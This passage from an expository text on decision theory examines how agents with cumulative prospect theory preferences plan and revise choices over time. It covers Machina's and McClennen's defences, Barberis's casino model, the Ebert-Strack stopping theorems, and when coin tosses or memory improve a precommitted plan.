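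Etchart-Vincent proposes a test that reveals this by comparing the agent's behaviour in the original tree with its behaviour in a version where it must choose irrevocably before any uncertainty resolves. The sophisticated agent gambles in that version but takes the money in the original tree. The precommitted agent gambles in both. The nested agent takes the money in both, because the two stages remain even when it has to choose in advance.

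An observer who sees only the second stage could easily conclude that the precommitted agent is inconsistent. The agent turns down $3,000 for an 80% chance of $4,000, but takes the $3,000 if someone later offers it the same choice with no first stage. Someone who saw it choose only the gamble might even conclude that it does not weight probabilities at all. The agent has carried out its best plan in both problems, but an observer has to know the odds it faced at the start to interpret its choice correctly.

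### Machina's defence of past risks

Machina rejects consequentialism. He argues that an agent that violates independence does not value each branch of a gamble separately, so there is no reason to expect it to start doing so once the other branches become impossible. In his view, a risk that the agent bore but that did not materialise can still affect what the agent wants next, like a meal already eaten.

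Suppose the agent reached the choice between p and q with probability α and would otherwise have received r. Machina's agent continues to rank p and q by the values of αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. At the second stage of the $3,000 game, it therefore compares the same values as at the start, 385.5 and 333.7, and gambles willingly. It would pay nothing to be free of the plan, whereas an agent held to the plan only by a contract would pay up to $730 of the $3,000 to escape the contract.

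In his best-known example, a mother has one indivisible gift for her two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to choosing one herself. Abigail wins the toss, and Benjamin asks for another. If the mother looked only at what can still happen, she would face her original problem again and would have to agree. She refuses because Benjamin has already had his chance.

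This example is persuasive partly because it involves fairness. Gul and Lantto suggest that it may therefore have little relevance to rational choice under risk in general. Hammond would instead describe the outcomes differently. If "Abigail gets the gift after a fair toss" and "Abigail gets the gift without one" are different consequences, the mother can satisfy independence and still refuse a second toss. Hammond admits that consequentialism becomes a tautology if the notion of consequence is broad enough, and wants the debate to be about which consequences matter. Redescribing outcomes this way is a problem for CPT because the objective was meant to evaluate the return alone, and the agent would now also care about how it came by its money.

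Machina's approach is also difficult in practice, because the agent has to remember every branch it has passed, including those that offered prizes it did not receive, as in the version of the game with the $5,000 payment. The agent also has to decide where its decision tree began. If past risks count, it is hard to say why last week's risks should not.

Gul and Lantto propose a compromise, weak consequentialism, under which past risk may matter only if it changed what the agent can get. If all the options at a later decision were already available at the start, and one of them was the best then, choosing it must still be optimal. For agents with continuous preferences that respect stochastic dominance and carry out their plans, Gul and Lantto prove that this condition is equivalent to betweenness, which requires an agent who is indifferent between two gambles to be indifferent between either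 of them and any random mixture of the two.

CPT fails this weaker requirement too. With the 1992 median parameters, the agent is indifferent between $2,270 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. A coin toss between the two gives a 40% chance of $4,000, a 50% chance of $2,270 and a 10% chance of nothing. The agent values this at $2,144, about $126 less than either option. A CPT agent that always carries out its plans must therefore take past risks into account even in some cases where they left its best option unchanged.

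### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen also defends agents that carry out their plans, but he allows that they may be tempted not to. A resolute agent may feel drawn to the $3,000 when the time comes to choose, but it gambles anyway because it decided to, without any outside constraint. McClennen compares the agent's earlier and later selves to people who can cooperate, and he argues that resolution is possible when both selves can expect to gain from it.

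In the basic $3,000 game, only the earlier self gains from resolute choice. It prefers the plan to gamble, but the later self would give up a sure $3,000 for a gamble worth $2,270 to it. McClennen's argument that both selves gain works better when the agent can take $800 at the start. A sophisticated agent takes the $800 because it cannot trust itself to gamble later. A resolute agent plays, which is worth $868 to the earlier self, and if it reaches the second stage, the later self has a gamble worth $2,270 instead of the $800.

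Even then, the later self would do even better by taking the $3,000, because on arrival the agent already has the benefit of having been willing to gamble. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983 isolates this problem. A billionaire offers you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so you will then have no reason to drink the toxin. If you foresee this, it is hard to see how you can form the intention. Strotz had already objected that it is not rational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best, if it is not the best now.

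Etchart-Vincent thinks such arguments are too strong, and draws on the psychologist George Ainslie's account of private rules. In this account, breaking a rule once sets a precedent that makes later breaches more likely, so giving in to a single temptation endangers the whole rule. This gives an agent a reason to keep to its plan if it expects many similar choices, but not if it plays the $3,000 game once and never faces anything like it again.

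### The case for keeping independence

Hammond instead concludes from the conflict that the agent should stop violating independence. In *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, Hammond (2022) starts from comparisons between pairs of consequences and asks when they can guide behaviour through every finite decision tree without leading to a result that the agent could have foreseen it would regret. Regret over bad luck does not count. He proves that the comparisons must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy independence and a related condition for uncertain events. Preferences of the kind Machina defends violate independence, so they are irrational by this standard.

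The proof assumes that the same comparisons determine the agent's choice at every point in a decision tree, however the agent got there. Machina denies that they should, so he can accept the theorem but reject its application to his agent. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) instead challenges the claim that agents who violate independence end up badly off by their own standards. It argues that if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects are part of what it ultimately cares about, its choices over time do not prove it irrational.

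Whether the naive agent in the $3,000 game chose badly by its own preferences depends on when those preferences are measured. At the start, it valued the plan it later abandoned at $868 and the one it ended up following at $737. On arrival, however, it took $3,000 instead of a gamble it then valued at $2,270. Calling that choice a mistake requires a reason to give the earlier preferences more authority than the later ones.

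## Gamblers who never stop and gamblers who never start

The naive agent can change its plan only once in the $3,000 game, but it can do so repeatedly in a game with many rounds. With common CPT parameters and a rich enough choice of bets, a naive agent never stops gambling, while a sophisticated agent that cannot commit to a plan never starts.

### Planned and actual play in a five-round casino

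Barberis works through a casino with five rounds of fair $10 bets. His main example uses α = 0.95, λ = 1.5 and a weighting parameter of 0.5 for both gains and losses, so the agent is less loss-averse than the 1992 medians imply but distorts probabilities more. It would turn down a single $10 bet, which has a CPT value of −1.6. It enters the casino anyway because of the plan it can follow there. It intends to leave if it loses the first bet or if its winnings later fall back to zero, and otherwise to play to the end. The plan produces these final results:

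| Result | $50 | $30 | $10 | $0 | −$10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/32 | 3/32 | 2/32 | 10/32 | 16/32 |

The mean is still zero, but the distribution has positive skew, with frequent small losses and rare large gains. Because the agent overweights the small chance of $50, it values the plan at 3.0. Barberis calls this a loss-exit plan because the agent expects to stay longer if it is winning than if it is losing. Under a gain-exit plan, the agent expects to stay longer if it is losing.

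Suppose the agent wins its first four bets. It can leave with $40 or play the last round, which takes it to $50 or $30. It has at least $30 either way, so only the value above $30 matters to the choice. At the start, the agent has a 1/16 chance of winning four bets and a 1/32 chance of winning five, and it compares

play on: [v(50) − v(30)] × w(1/32) = 15.81 × 0.131 = 2.07

leave: [v(40) − v(30)] × w(1/16) = 7.95 × 0.168 = 1.34

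It therefore plans to play on. After four wins the two probabilities are 1/2 and 1, and the comparison becomes

play on: 15.81 × w(1/2) = 15.81 × 0.354 = 5.59

leave: 7.95 × 1 = 7.95

Barberis shows that the agent now leaves for every α and every weighting parameter between 0 and 1. The value function is concave for gains, so the step from $30 to $40 is worth at least half of the step from $30 to $50, and the agent gives an even chance of the larger step a weight of less than one half.

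After four losses, the same numbers apply with the signs reversed. An agent that is $40 down can leave or play for −$30 or −$50. At the start, the agent prefers a plan to leave at this point because it overweights the 1/32 chance of losing $50. Once it is $40 down, that loss has a probability of 1/2, which the agent underweights, so it prefers to play on.

The naive agent changes its mind after just one loss. It planned to leave if it lost the first bet, but once it is $10 down, leaving is worth −13.4 to it, while playing one more round and then leaving is worth −9.1. So it stays, and it makes the same choice after every further loss. It ends up playing to the last round when it is behind and leaving early when it is ahead, which is close to the opposite of its plan.

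The precommitted agent carries out the original plan. Barberis finds that its later preferences conflict with the plan mostly when it is losing, and bringing little cash is then an effective restraint. When the agent is winning, the casino has a reason to help it keep to the plan. He suggests that this is why some casinos give free meals and rooms to customers who are ahead and might otherwise go home.

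A sophisticated agent with the same parameters works backwards from the last round. It finds that it would leave whenever it was ahead, and that once it was $20 down it would keep playing until it had won everything back or the evening ended. After losing the first bet, it would leave, because leaving is worth −13.4 and playing on is worth −14.7, given that it cannot rely on itself to stop after one more round. Since it would leave after the first bet whether it wins or loses, entering the casino amounts to playing a single fair bet. It does not want that bet, so it stays out.

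### How the results vary with the parameters

Barberis repeated the exercise for 8,000 parameter combinations, using twenty evenly spaced values each of α (0 to 1), the weighting parameter (0.3 to 1) and λ (1 to 4). The naive and precommitted agents start with the same plan, and both enter for 1,813 of the combinations. They start with a loss-exit plan in 1,021 of these cases, and the naive agent then does roughly the opposite in all of them.

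In the other 792 cases the agents enter with a gain-exit plan, and the naive agent largely keeps to it. Most of these combinations have a low α, a low λ or very mild weighting. Agents can enter with such a plan even without probability weighting. For example, an agent with α = 0.5 and λ = 1.2 can plan to leave as soon as it is $10 ahead and otherwise play to the end. It then wins $10 with probability 22/32 and loses $10, $30 or $50 with probabilities 5/32, 4/32 and 1/32. The plan has a value of about 0.5, because the low α makes a loss of $50 only slightly more than twice as bad as a loss of $10.

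The sophisticated agent without commitment enters for only 753 combinations, always with a gain-exit strategy and always far from the 1992 estimates. Barberis suggests that reasoning like this agent's may be part of why most Americans do not gamble in casinos. The counts depend on the grid, which includes as many values of λ near 4 as near 2, so they do not show what share of people would gamble. The evidence for the reversal is stronger, because Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2023) found it in brokerage data and experiments.

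At the 1992 medians, five rounds are too few for any of these agents to enter. To see what a longer evening would change, Barberis takes the plan from the five-round example and extends it to T rounds. The chance of finishing T + 2 − 2j bets ahead without ever returning to zero is

2^(−T) × [C(T − 1, j − 1) − C(T − 1, j − 2)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero when k is negative. With these probabilities he can compute the plan's CPT value for any T. Using 0.65 for both weighting parameters, midway between the 1992 medians for gains and losses, he finds that the value first becomes positive at 26 rounds.

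That figure is sensitive to the probability weighting. Hu and colleagues apply the same condition with separate median weighting parameters for gains and losses, and find that 20 rounds are enough. When they swap the two parameters, so that the agent distorts losses more than gains, they find no worthwhile plan in fewer than 39 rounds. CPT can thus explain why someone with typical parameters enters a casino that offers only even bets, but only if the person can play many rounds.

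Barberis also removes the deadline. In this version the agent wins each $10 bet with probability 0.45 and must leave if it is ever $1,000 down. With the parameters of the five-round example, the best initial plan is to stop at a gain of $70 or a loss of $10. This plan has a 5.6% chance of winning the $70 and loses $5.53 on average, but its CPT value is slightly positive. When the naive agent has lost $10, it finds another plan that looks better than leaving. It keeps doing this for as long as it is behind, until it reaches the $1,000 limit.

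### A preference for small skewed lotteries

Ebert and Strack showed that this can happen at every level of wealth, for winners as well as losers. They start with a single gamble and make two assumptions.

The first concerns the value function. It may have kinks, as it does at the reference point, but they must be finite. Let λ be the largest ratio, at any level of wealth, of the slope just to the left to the slope just to the right. The second assumption is that probability weighting is strong enough to outweigh this loss aversion. For some probability p,

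w⁺(p) > λp / (1 − p + λp)

w⁻(1 − p) < (1 − p) / (1 − p + λp)

The assumption holds if w⁺ at probability 0 and w⁻ at probability 1 both have slopes greater than λ. The 1992 weighting functions are infinitely steep at both ends, so they satisfy it for any λ.

Now take a lottery that wins (1 − p)ε with probability p and otherwise loses pε. It is fair for every ε. If ε is small, the value function is practically straight over the range of the lottery, except for a possible kink at the agent's present wealth. An agent at its reference point therefore accepts the lottery if

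(1 − p) × w⁺(p) > λ × p × w⁻(1 − p)

With p = 0.05, the agent can win 19 for every 1 it can lose. The 1992 weighting functions give w⁺(0.05) = 0.132 and w⁻(0.95) = 0.850. With a linear value function and λ = 2.25, the gain contributes 19 × 0.132 = 2.50 and the loss subtracts 2.25 × 0.850 = 1.91, so the agent accepts the lottery.

Away from the reference point there is usually no kink, and accepting is easier. An agent that is already ahead accepts if w⁺(0.05) exceeds 0.05, and one that is behind accepts if 1 − w⁻(0.95), which is 0.150, exceeds 0.05. Both conditions hold comfortably. Ebert and Strack call this result skewness preference in the small, meaning that whatever its wealth, the agent strictly prefers some arbitrarily small fair lottery to keeping what it has. Because the preference is strict, the agent also accepts a lottery with slightly unfair odds. They calculate that p, the probability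 of winning the prize, can be as high as 7.2% with the 1992 weighting and λ = 2.25.

The power value function that Tversky and Kahneman used does not satisfy the first assumption, because its slope is infinite at the reference point. Ebert and Strack treat it separately and obtain similar results, but it changes which lotteries the agent accepts. With α = 0.88, the agent refuses the 19-to-1 lottery because the gain contributes 1.76 and the loss subtracts 1.91. Shrinking the stakes does not change this decision, since it multiplies both amounts by the same factor. The agent does accept a more skewed lottery with a 1% chance of winning 99 and a loss of 1 otherwise, for which the amounts are 3.15 and 2.13.

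### Why the naive agent never stops

In their second step, Ebert and Strack let wealth move continuously, as in standard models of stock prices. The agent can stop at any moment and continues whenever some plan looks better than stopping immediately.

Suppose the process is fair and stands at 100, and the agent considers stopping at 99 or 119, whichever comes first. The process reaches 119 first with probability 1/20, so this plan is the 19-to-1 lottery. The agent values this lottery more than stopping immediately, so it continues. If the process falls to 99, the agent had planned to stop, but it can now consider stopping at 98 or 118. If the process rises to 119, the agent can consider 118 and 138. It can always choose thresholds close enough together to produce a lottery that it likes, so stopping never looks best.

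The result also holds for processes that lose money on average. Ebert and Strack rescale wealth so that the process becomes fair and adjust the value function to match, which leaves the size of any kink unchanged. This works because random movement matters much more than the average trend over very short distances. Consider a process that falls by 1 a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1. From any starting point, its chance of rising by 19 before falling by 1 is practically zero. But it rises by 0.19 before falling by 0.01 with probability 0.041, and by 0.019 before falling by 0.001 with probability 0.049. Even at 0.041, an agent with linear value and the 1992 weighting accepts, because it values the possible gain at 2.26 and the possible loss at 1.95, in units of 0.01.

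A naive agent therefore gambles until it is bankrupt, even in a casino where customers lose money on average. It never exercises an option with no expiry date on a stock that tends to fall, even when it could profit immediately. Many investors sell winning stocks sooner than losing ones, but the naive agent sells neither. Ebert and Strack regard these predictions as unrealistic. They also show that the predictions are unusual, because even a very risk-loving expected-utility maximiser stops if the process loses money fast enough and does not vary too much.

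Other ways of distorting probabilities need not have this effect. Dertwinkel-Kalt (2023), in *Optimal Stopping in a Dynamic Salience Model*, studied agents that give extra weight to outcomes that stand out. A naive agent of this kind also accepts some gambles with negative expected value, but it stops any process of the standard type that falls fast enough. Within CPT, Henderson, Hobson and Tse (2017), in *Randomized strategies and prospect theory in a dynamic context*, showed that a naive agent may stop if its plans can include coin tosses.

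### Why the sophisticated agent never starts

Strack and Ebert later studied the sophisticated agent without commitment and reached the opposite extreme. *Never, Ever Getting Started*, a 2016 working paper since published in *Mathematical Finance*, finds that for most CPT specifications this agent never gambles or invests in the stock market, however high the expected gain. The agent takes fewer risks than an expected-utility maximiser with the same value function and no probability weighting.

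Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, summarise the argument, which assumes that the agent chooses among plans with an upper and a lower threshold and distorts small chances of large losses arbitrarily strongly. Near the upper threshold of any such plan, the agent has little left to gain and a small chance of falling all the way to the lower threshold. This gamble is negatively skewed, so the agent would rather stop than follow the plan.

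For example, suppose an agent with linear value gambles on a fair process and plans to stop when its winnings reach 0 or 20. With winnings of 1, it has a 5% chance of reaching 20. It gives that chance a weight of 0.132, so it values the plan at 20 × 0.132 = 2.6 and prefers it to stopping with 1. With winnings of 19, it has a 95% chance of reaching 20 but gives that chance a weight of only 0.79. The plan is now worth 15.9, so the agent prefers to stop with 19. It would stop at any winnings above about 6.8, where its chance of reaching 20 exceeds 0.34 and it underweights that chance.

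A naive agent with winnings of 1 would start anyway. A sophisticated agent knows that it would quit before reaching 20, so it cannot use 20 as its target. It would also quit just short of any lower target. Since it would not keep to any target above its current winnings, it stops where it is.

In this model, even a strong upward trend does not make the gambler stick to the plan. Close to the upper threshold, the remaining gain and the chance of a large fall both shrink in proportion to the distance. The 1992 weighting function is infinitely steep near certainty, so the weight on that chance shrinks much more slowly than the chance itself. At a small enough distance, the possible fall therefore always matters more to the gambler than the remaining gain.

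However, the agent may prefer to quit early only when it is very close to its target. Suppose winnings rise by 1 a day on average, with a daily standard deviation of 1, and the agent plans to stop at 0 or 5. With a linear value function and the 1992 weighting function, it prefers to quit early only within about 0.0001 of 5. In continuous time, the process passes through that interval on its way to 5 and the agent can stop there, which is enough to undermine the plan. The same thing happens to every lower target. An agent that reconsidered once an hour would almost never be that close to 5 without having already passed it.

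The never-starting theorem therefore needs stronger assumptions than the never-stopping theorem. It relies on how the agent weights extremely small chances of a fall, far below 1%, the smallest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The naive agent in the never-stopping theorem continues because of lotteries with a chance of several per cent, for which there is direct evidence. However, when the process loses money quickly, that theorem requires that the agent be free to stop after very small movements.

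### Deadlines and fixed stakes

Both theorems have exceptions in a casino with a fixed number of rounds. With one round left, the sophisticated agent has no later self to anticipate, so even this agent accepts a bet that is good enough. For example, with the 1992 median parameter estimates, an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10 is acceptable because the gain adds 24.2 to the bet's value and the loss subtracts only 7.7.

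Hu and colleagues studied evenings of up to 20 fair $1 bets and allowed agents to toss coins to decide whether to continue. They prove that, under mild conditions that the 1992 functions meet, a naive agent with one round left leaves if it is ahead and plays if it is behind. A naive agent that is behind also plays in every earlier round, however long the evening, because it can still plan to take one more bet and then leave. The never-stopping result therefore holds without continuous time or tiny stakes as long as the agent is behind. An agent that is ahead may leave well before the last round.

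They also compared the agents over ten rounds for four sets of parameters, all with λ = 1.5 and the same weighting parameter for gains and losses.

| α | Weighting parameter | Precommitted | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | Loss-exit | Gain-exit | Stays out |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Loss-exit | Gain-exit | Stays out |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | Gain-exit | Gain-exit | Gain-exit |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | Stays out | Stays out | Stays out |

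When the weighting parameter is 0.95, the agents hardly distort probabilities, and all three behave almost identically. With stronger weighting, the naive and precommitted agents do nearly opposite things, and the sophisticated agent refuses to play. Hu and colleagues prove that the sophisticated agent never stops later than the naive one. The naive agent stops when stopping is the best of all plans, and stopping is then also the best of the plans the sophisticated agent can trust itself to carry out.

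The deadline stops a winning naive agent because fair even bets at a fixed stake have no skew. The agent can create skew only by combining rounds, and near the end too few rounds remain. Ebert and Strack note that a casino can remove this limit by offering a skewed bet in every round. In their example, the agent can bet on a single number in French roulette each round, and a naive agent with the 1992 preferences plays to the last round however many there are. The usual bet pays 35 times the stake with probability 1/37, so it loses money on average. At the reference point, however, the agent still finds it attractive, because the possible gain adds 2.18 to the bet's value and the possible loss subtracts only 2.02.

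Letting the agent choose its stakes has a similar effect. Suppose it bets $1 on a fair coin and stakes the whole amount again after each win. Five wins in a row give it a profit of $31, and any loss costs it the original dollar. At the 1992 median parameters, the gain has a weighted value of 2.12 and the loss 2.00, so five rounds are enough to make the agent start gambling, compared with about 20 at a fixed stake. Ebert and Strack show that, without a deadline, even-money bets with variable stakes also lead to never stopping. They expect their theorem to fail mainly where bets are large and roughly symmetric, as in blackjack at $10,000 a hand or with expensive investments that cannot be divided.

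### Agents that start and stop

Continuous time alone does not make agents gamble forever or never start. Huang and colleagues studied the sale of an asset whose price follows geometric Brownian motion, the standard model of stock prices. Their model keeps CPT's probability weighting but leaves out loss aversion, because payoffs are never negative.

In one of their examples, the agent holds an option without an expiry date to buy the asset for a fixed price, and its weighting function is

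w(p) = ½(p² + p)

This function underweights every probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the fixed price is $100 and the asset's price has no upward or downward trend. If the price now stands at s, the chance that it will ever reach a higher price b is s/b, so the plan to exercise at b is worth w(s/b) × (b − 100). For any s above 100, setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best target:

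b = 200s / (s − 100)

At a price of $150, the naive agent plans to wait for $600. That plan is worth 78, while exercising now is worth 50. If the price rises to $200, the best target falls to $400. The target keeps falling as the price rises until both reach $300, where the agent exercises. The agent is time-inconsistent because it exercises at half the price it planned to wait for at $150, but it does stop.

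A sophisticated agent can also wait for $300. Let p = s/300 be the chance of reaching that price from s. Waiting is worth 200 × ½(p² + p) = 100p² + 100p, and exercising immediately is worth 300p − 100. The difference is 100(1 − p)², which is positive at every price below $300, so the agent never wants to exercise early and keeps to the plan.

The difference comes from the weighting function. Its slope at probability 0 is ½, so the naive agent does not overweight small chances of a large gain and eventually finds no lottery that it likes. Its slope at probability 1 is 1.5 rather than infinite, so a small chance of falling just below $300 does not make the plan unattractive.

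But people don't usually weight probabilities this way. When Huang and colleagues use the common shape, which overweights small probabilities and has an infinite slope at 0, the naive agent again waits forever to exercise the same option. If it takes into account that it will never exercise later, it exercises at once, because the price eventually falls towards zero. Under this weighting, the naive agent does stop if the payoff has a maximum, because it has nothing to gain by continuing once it reaches that maximum.

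The sophisticated agent with the milder weighting function could also exercise at once at every price, because an agent that expects to exercise a moment later whatever happens gains nothing by waiting. Huang and colleagues note that stopping everywhere is an equilibrium in every problem of this kind. To predict that a sophisticated agent will never start, one must therefore show that staying out is an equilibrium and rule out any others. In the option example, the plan to wait for $300 is another equilibrium.

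## Why a committed planner may toss coins and remember the past

A precommitted agent need not worry about what its later selves will want, but under CPT its best plan sometimes requires tossing a coin or remembering the order in which it won and lost. Neither is needed when the objective is expected return, because every finite MDP then has an optimal policy that is deterministic and Markov. Such a policy assigns one action to each state and date, regardless of how the agent got there. Barberis considered only plans of this kind in his casino model.

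### A coin toss that beats both options

An agent with α = 0.5, λ = 1 and a weighting parameter of 0.5 for both gains and losses visits a casino that offers two rounds of fair $1 bets. Its best deterministic plan is to play the first round, then leave after a loss or play again after a win. Under this plan, it gains $2 with probability 1/4, breaks even with probability 1/4 and loses $1 with probability 1/2. The agent could instead toss a fair coin at the door, follow this plan on heads and go home on tails.

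| Plan | Chance of +$2 | Chance of −$1 | Weighted gain | Weighted loss | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.379 | 0.354 | 0.025 |
| Toss a coin | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0.301 | 0.268 | 0.033 |

The CPT agent prefers the coin toss to both staying out and playing, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would value it halfway between the two. The toss halves the probabilities of the gain and the loss, but the weighted gain falls by only 21% and the weighted loss by only 24%, so the difference between them grows.

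Hu and colleagues report that the best plan for this game has a value of 0.049, almost twice the best value without coin tosses. The agent randomizes two decisions, entering with a probability of about 0.85 and, after a win, playing on with a probability of about 0.37.

The property that CPT lacks here is quasi-convexity. A valuation V is quasi-convex if, for any two distributions F and G and any probability p,

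V(pF + (1 − p)G) ≤ max{V(F), V(G)}

Under expected utility, a mixture is never better than the better of its two components, because its value is a weighted average of theirs.

CPT favours mixing only in some cases. The coin toss between $2,270 and an 80% chance of $4,000 was worth less to the agent than either option. For gains, mixing tends to help where the weighting function is concave, which is below a probability of about 0.3 for the 1992 function. For small chances of loss, the same concavity makes mixing less attractive, because the weight then multiplies a negative value.

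### How memory can stand in for a coin

*Path-Dependent and Randomized Strategies in Barberis’ Casino Gambling Model* (He, Hu, Obłój and Zhou, 2016) shows that a path-dependent plan, which may use the whole betting history, can beat every deterministic Markov plan, which depends only on the date and current winnings. A randomised Markov plan, which uses coin tosses but no memory, can do better still. Hu (2016), in *Casino gambling problem under probability weighting*, gives an example with six rounds, α = 0.9, λ = 2.25 and a weighting parameter of 0.4. The best deterministic Markov plan has a value of 0.250440, the best path-dependent plan 0.250693, and a randomised plan 0.250702. These differences are tiny, but the team had found the randomised plan by trial and error, and Hu and colleagues later raised its value to 0.257483 with a proper algorithm.

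Any path-dependent plan has a randomised Markov plan that does equally well. Suppose the agent plans to leave when it is $1 ahead after three rounds, but only if it lost the first round. Three equally likely histories lead to that point: win-win-loss, win-loss-win and loss-win-win. If the agent has kept playing along all three, it leaves in one case out of three. It could instead ignore the history and leave with probability 1/3.

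The general proof repeats this replacement at every point in the tree:

1. For each date and amount of winnings, find the probability that the original plan stops there, given that the agent has arrived and is still playing.
2. Replace the plan's instruction with an independent coin that stops with that probability.
3. Move forward one round at a time. If both plans are equally likely to be still playing at each point in one round, they stop there equally often. The next bet does not depend on the history, so they are also equally likely to reach each point in the next round.

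Both plans therefore produce the same distribution of final winnings, so they have the same CPT value. Lepel and Barakat rely on the same averaging to replace history-dependent policies.

The converse fails because past outcomes can produce only some probabilities, while a biased coin can produce any. Before entering the casino, a gambler has no history, so no deterministic plan can make him enter with probability 0.85. After three fair rounds, each history has probability 1/8, so a deterministic plan can choose an action only with a probability that is a multiple of 1/8.

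An agent could toss all the coins of a randomised Markov plan before the first bet and write down the results. The resulting list assigns "play" or "leave" to every point, so it is a deterministic Markov plan. The randomised plan is therefore a mixture of deterministic Markov plans. If the valuation is quasi-convex, at least one of these plans is at least as good as the mixture, so the agent can pick that one and needs neither coins nor memory. Expected utility is quasi-convex, which is why an expected-utility maximiser in the casino loses nothing by ignoring both. The argument fails for CPT because a CPT valuation need not be quasi-convex.

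### How much a coin is worth

The benefit of a coin varies greatly between the cases that Hu and colleagues computed:

| Rounds | α | Weighting parameter | λ | Best value without coin or memory | Best value with a coin | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0254 | 0.0493 | 94% |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.0581 | 0.0657 | 13% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.33694 | 0.33696 | 0.006% |
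| 6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.25 | 0.2504 | 0.2575 | 2.8% |

The five-round case is Barberis's main example. The randomised solution differs from his plan at only two points, both just before the last round, where his gambler plays on. The agent instead leaves with probability 0.00864 after four wins and 0.0368 after three wins and one loss.

The agent's choice after winning four $10 bets shows most clearly why its chance of leaving is so small. If it always plays on from there, it finishes with either $30 or $50, so its overall chance of finishing with at least $40 equals its chance of finishing with $50, which is 1/32. Leaving occasionally lowers the chance of $50 slightly and raises the chance of at least $40 by the same amount. Because both probabilities start at 1/32, the two decision weights at first change by equal amounts. But the agent values the step from $30 to $40 at 7.95 and the step from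 $40 to $50 at only 7.85, so a small chance of leaving makes the plan more valuable. With α = 0.95 the two steps are nearly equal in value, so leaving more often soon stops helping.

Access to a coin can also lead an agent to enter the casino. Tse (2016), in *Dynamic Economic Decision Problems under Behavioural Preferences and Market Imperfections*, gives a two-round example with α = 0.5, λ = 1.15 and a weighting parameter of 0.5. The agent stays out without a coin but enters with probability 0.47 when it can toss one.

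Hu and colleagues prove that an agent may even enter for a single fair bet if the ratio of the slope of w⁺ to the slope of w⁻ exceeds the loss aversion for that bet as the probability approaches zero. With the 1992 functions, this ratio grows without limit because γ = 0.61 is smaller than δ = 0.69, so the condition holds for any λ. A biased coin then gives the agent tiny, equal chances of winning and losing, and the agent inflates the chance of winning more than the chance of losing.

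The benefit of tossing a coin is small and depends on the parameters. At the 1992 median estimates, tossing a coin beats staying out only if the agent plays less than about once in 13,000 tosses. The best probability of playing is about one in 60,000, and for a $10 bet the agent values this opportunity at roughly 0.03 cents. If both weighting parameters are 0.65, a coin does not help when there is only one round. Hu and colleagues find that with these parameters the agent needs at least 25 rounds to enter, compared with 26 for Barberis's plan without a coin.

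### Can a coin make a naive agent stop?

Ebert and Strack's theorem that a naive agent never stops rests on comparing stopping immediately with gambling until wealth reaches an upper or lower threshold. Henderson and colleagues replied that the agent may prefer a random choice between these two strategies to either one alone.

An agent with linear value, λ = 2.25 and the 1992 weighting functions assigns a value of 0.59 to the earlier fair lottery, which wins 19 with probability 0.05 and otherwise loses 1, so the agent prefers the lottery to stopping. Stopping at once with probability 0.3 and taking the lottery otherwise is better still, with a value of 0.81. This mixture lowers the chance of winning to 0.035 and its weight from 0.132 to 0.109, a drop of about a sixth. It lowers the chance of losing from 0.95 to 0.665 and its weight from 0.850 to 0.562, a drop of about a third. The weight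 on losing falls by a larger proportion because the weighting function for losses is steep near certainty, so making a nearly certain loss somewhat less likely removes much of its weight.

Tse shows that some mixture beats the pure lottery whenever w⁻ is steeper at 1 − p than w⁺ is at p, where p is the chance of winning. With the 1992 functions, this holds for every p between 0.0023 and one half. This does not prove that a naive agent stops, because a third plan that continues for certain might beat the mixture. Tse therefore derives the best distribution of final wealth in two simplified examples. In one, gains beyond a certain size add no value, which is like a casino making big winners leave. In both, the best distribution gives some probability to ending exactly at the starting wealth, so the agent may stop there voluntarily. In a more general model, a naive agent may stop once it is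 far enough ahead.

Allowing coin tosses changes less for a naive agent that is losing in a casino with fixed stakes, because Hu and colleagues' proof that it always keeps gambling already covers them. In *Optimal Exit Time from Casino Gambling*, He, Hu and colleagues (2019) removed the deadline and found a weaker version of the same behaviour. For most realistic parameters, the naive gambler does not stop for certain at any level of loss, though it may toss a coin to decide whether to stop.

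Hu's slides give an example without a deadline, in which α is 0.5 for gains and 0.9 for losses. A gambler who is $4 down plans to leave at $5 down with probability 0.971, and otherwise to hold out for a large gain. Once $5 down, the gambler makes a new plan to leave at $6 down with probability 0.977, and never at $5 down.

These results do not contradict those of Henderson and colleagues, whose gambler can construct bets of any size and whose examples of stopping involve an agent that is even or ahead. A naive agent with a coin may thus sometimes stop gambling while it is ahead, but this does not show that the coin will keep it from chasing losses.

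### Thresholds drawn at random

An agent can sometimes randomise once, before starting, instead of tossing a coin at every step. Henderson, Hobson and Zeng (2018), in *Optimal Stopping and the Sufficiency of Randomized Threshold Strategies*, studied continuous processes whose behaviour depends only on their present level. If the agent cares only about the distribution of the final result and does not discount, it can draw a lower and an upper threshold at random before starting, then stop when the process first reaches either one. No other kind of plan gives a higher value. If the valuation is also quasi-convex and meets a mild continuity condition, the agent can fix the thresholds without a draw.

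For example, suppose the agent sets its lower threshold at −$10 and tosses a fair coin to choose between upper thresholds of $10 and $30. On a fair process, it finishes at −$10 with probability 5/8, at $10 with probability 1/4 and at $30 with probability 1/8. It could instead play until it first reaches −$10 or $10. Only if it reaches $10 would it toss the coin, to decide whether to leave or continue until it reaches $30 or −$10. Both plans give the same distribution, so a precommitted agent is indifferent between them.

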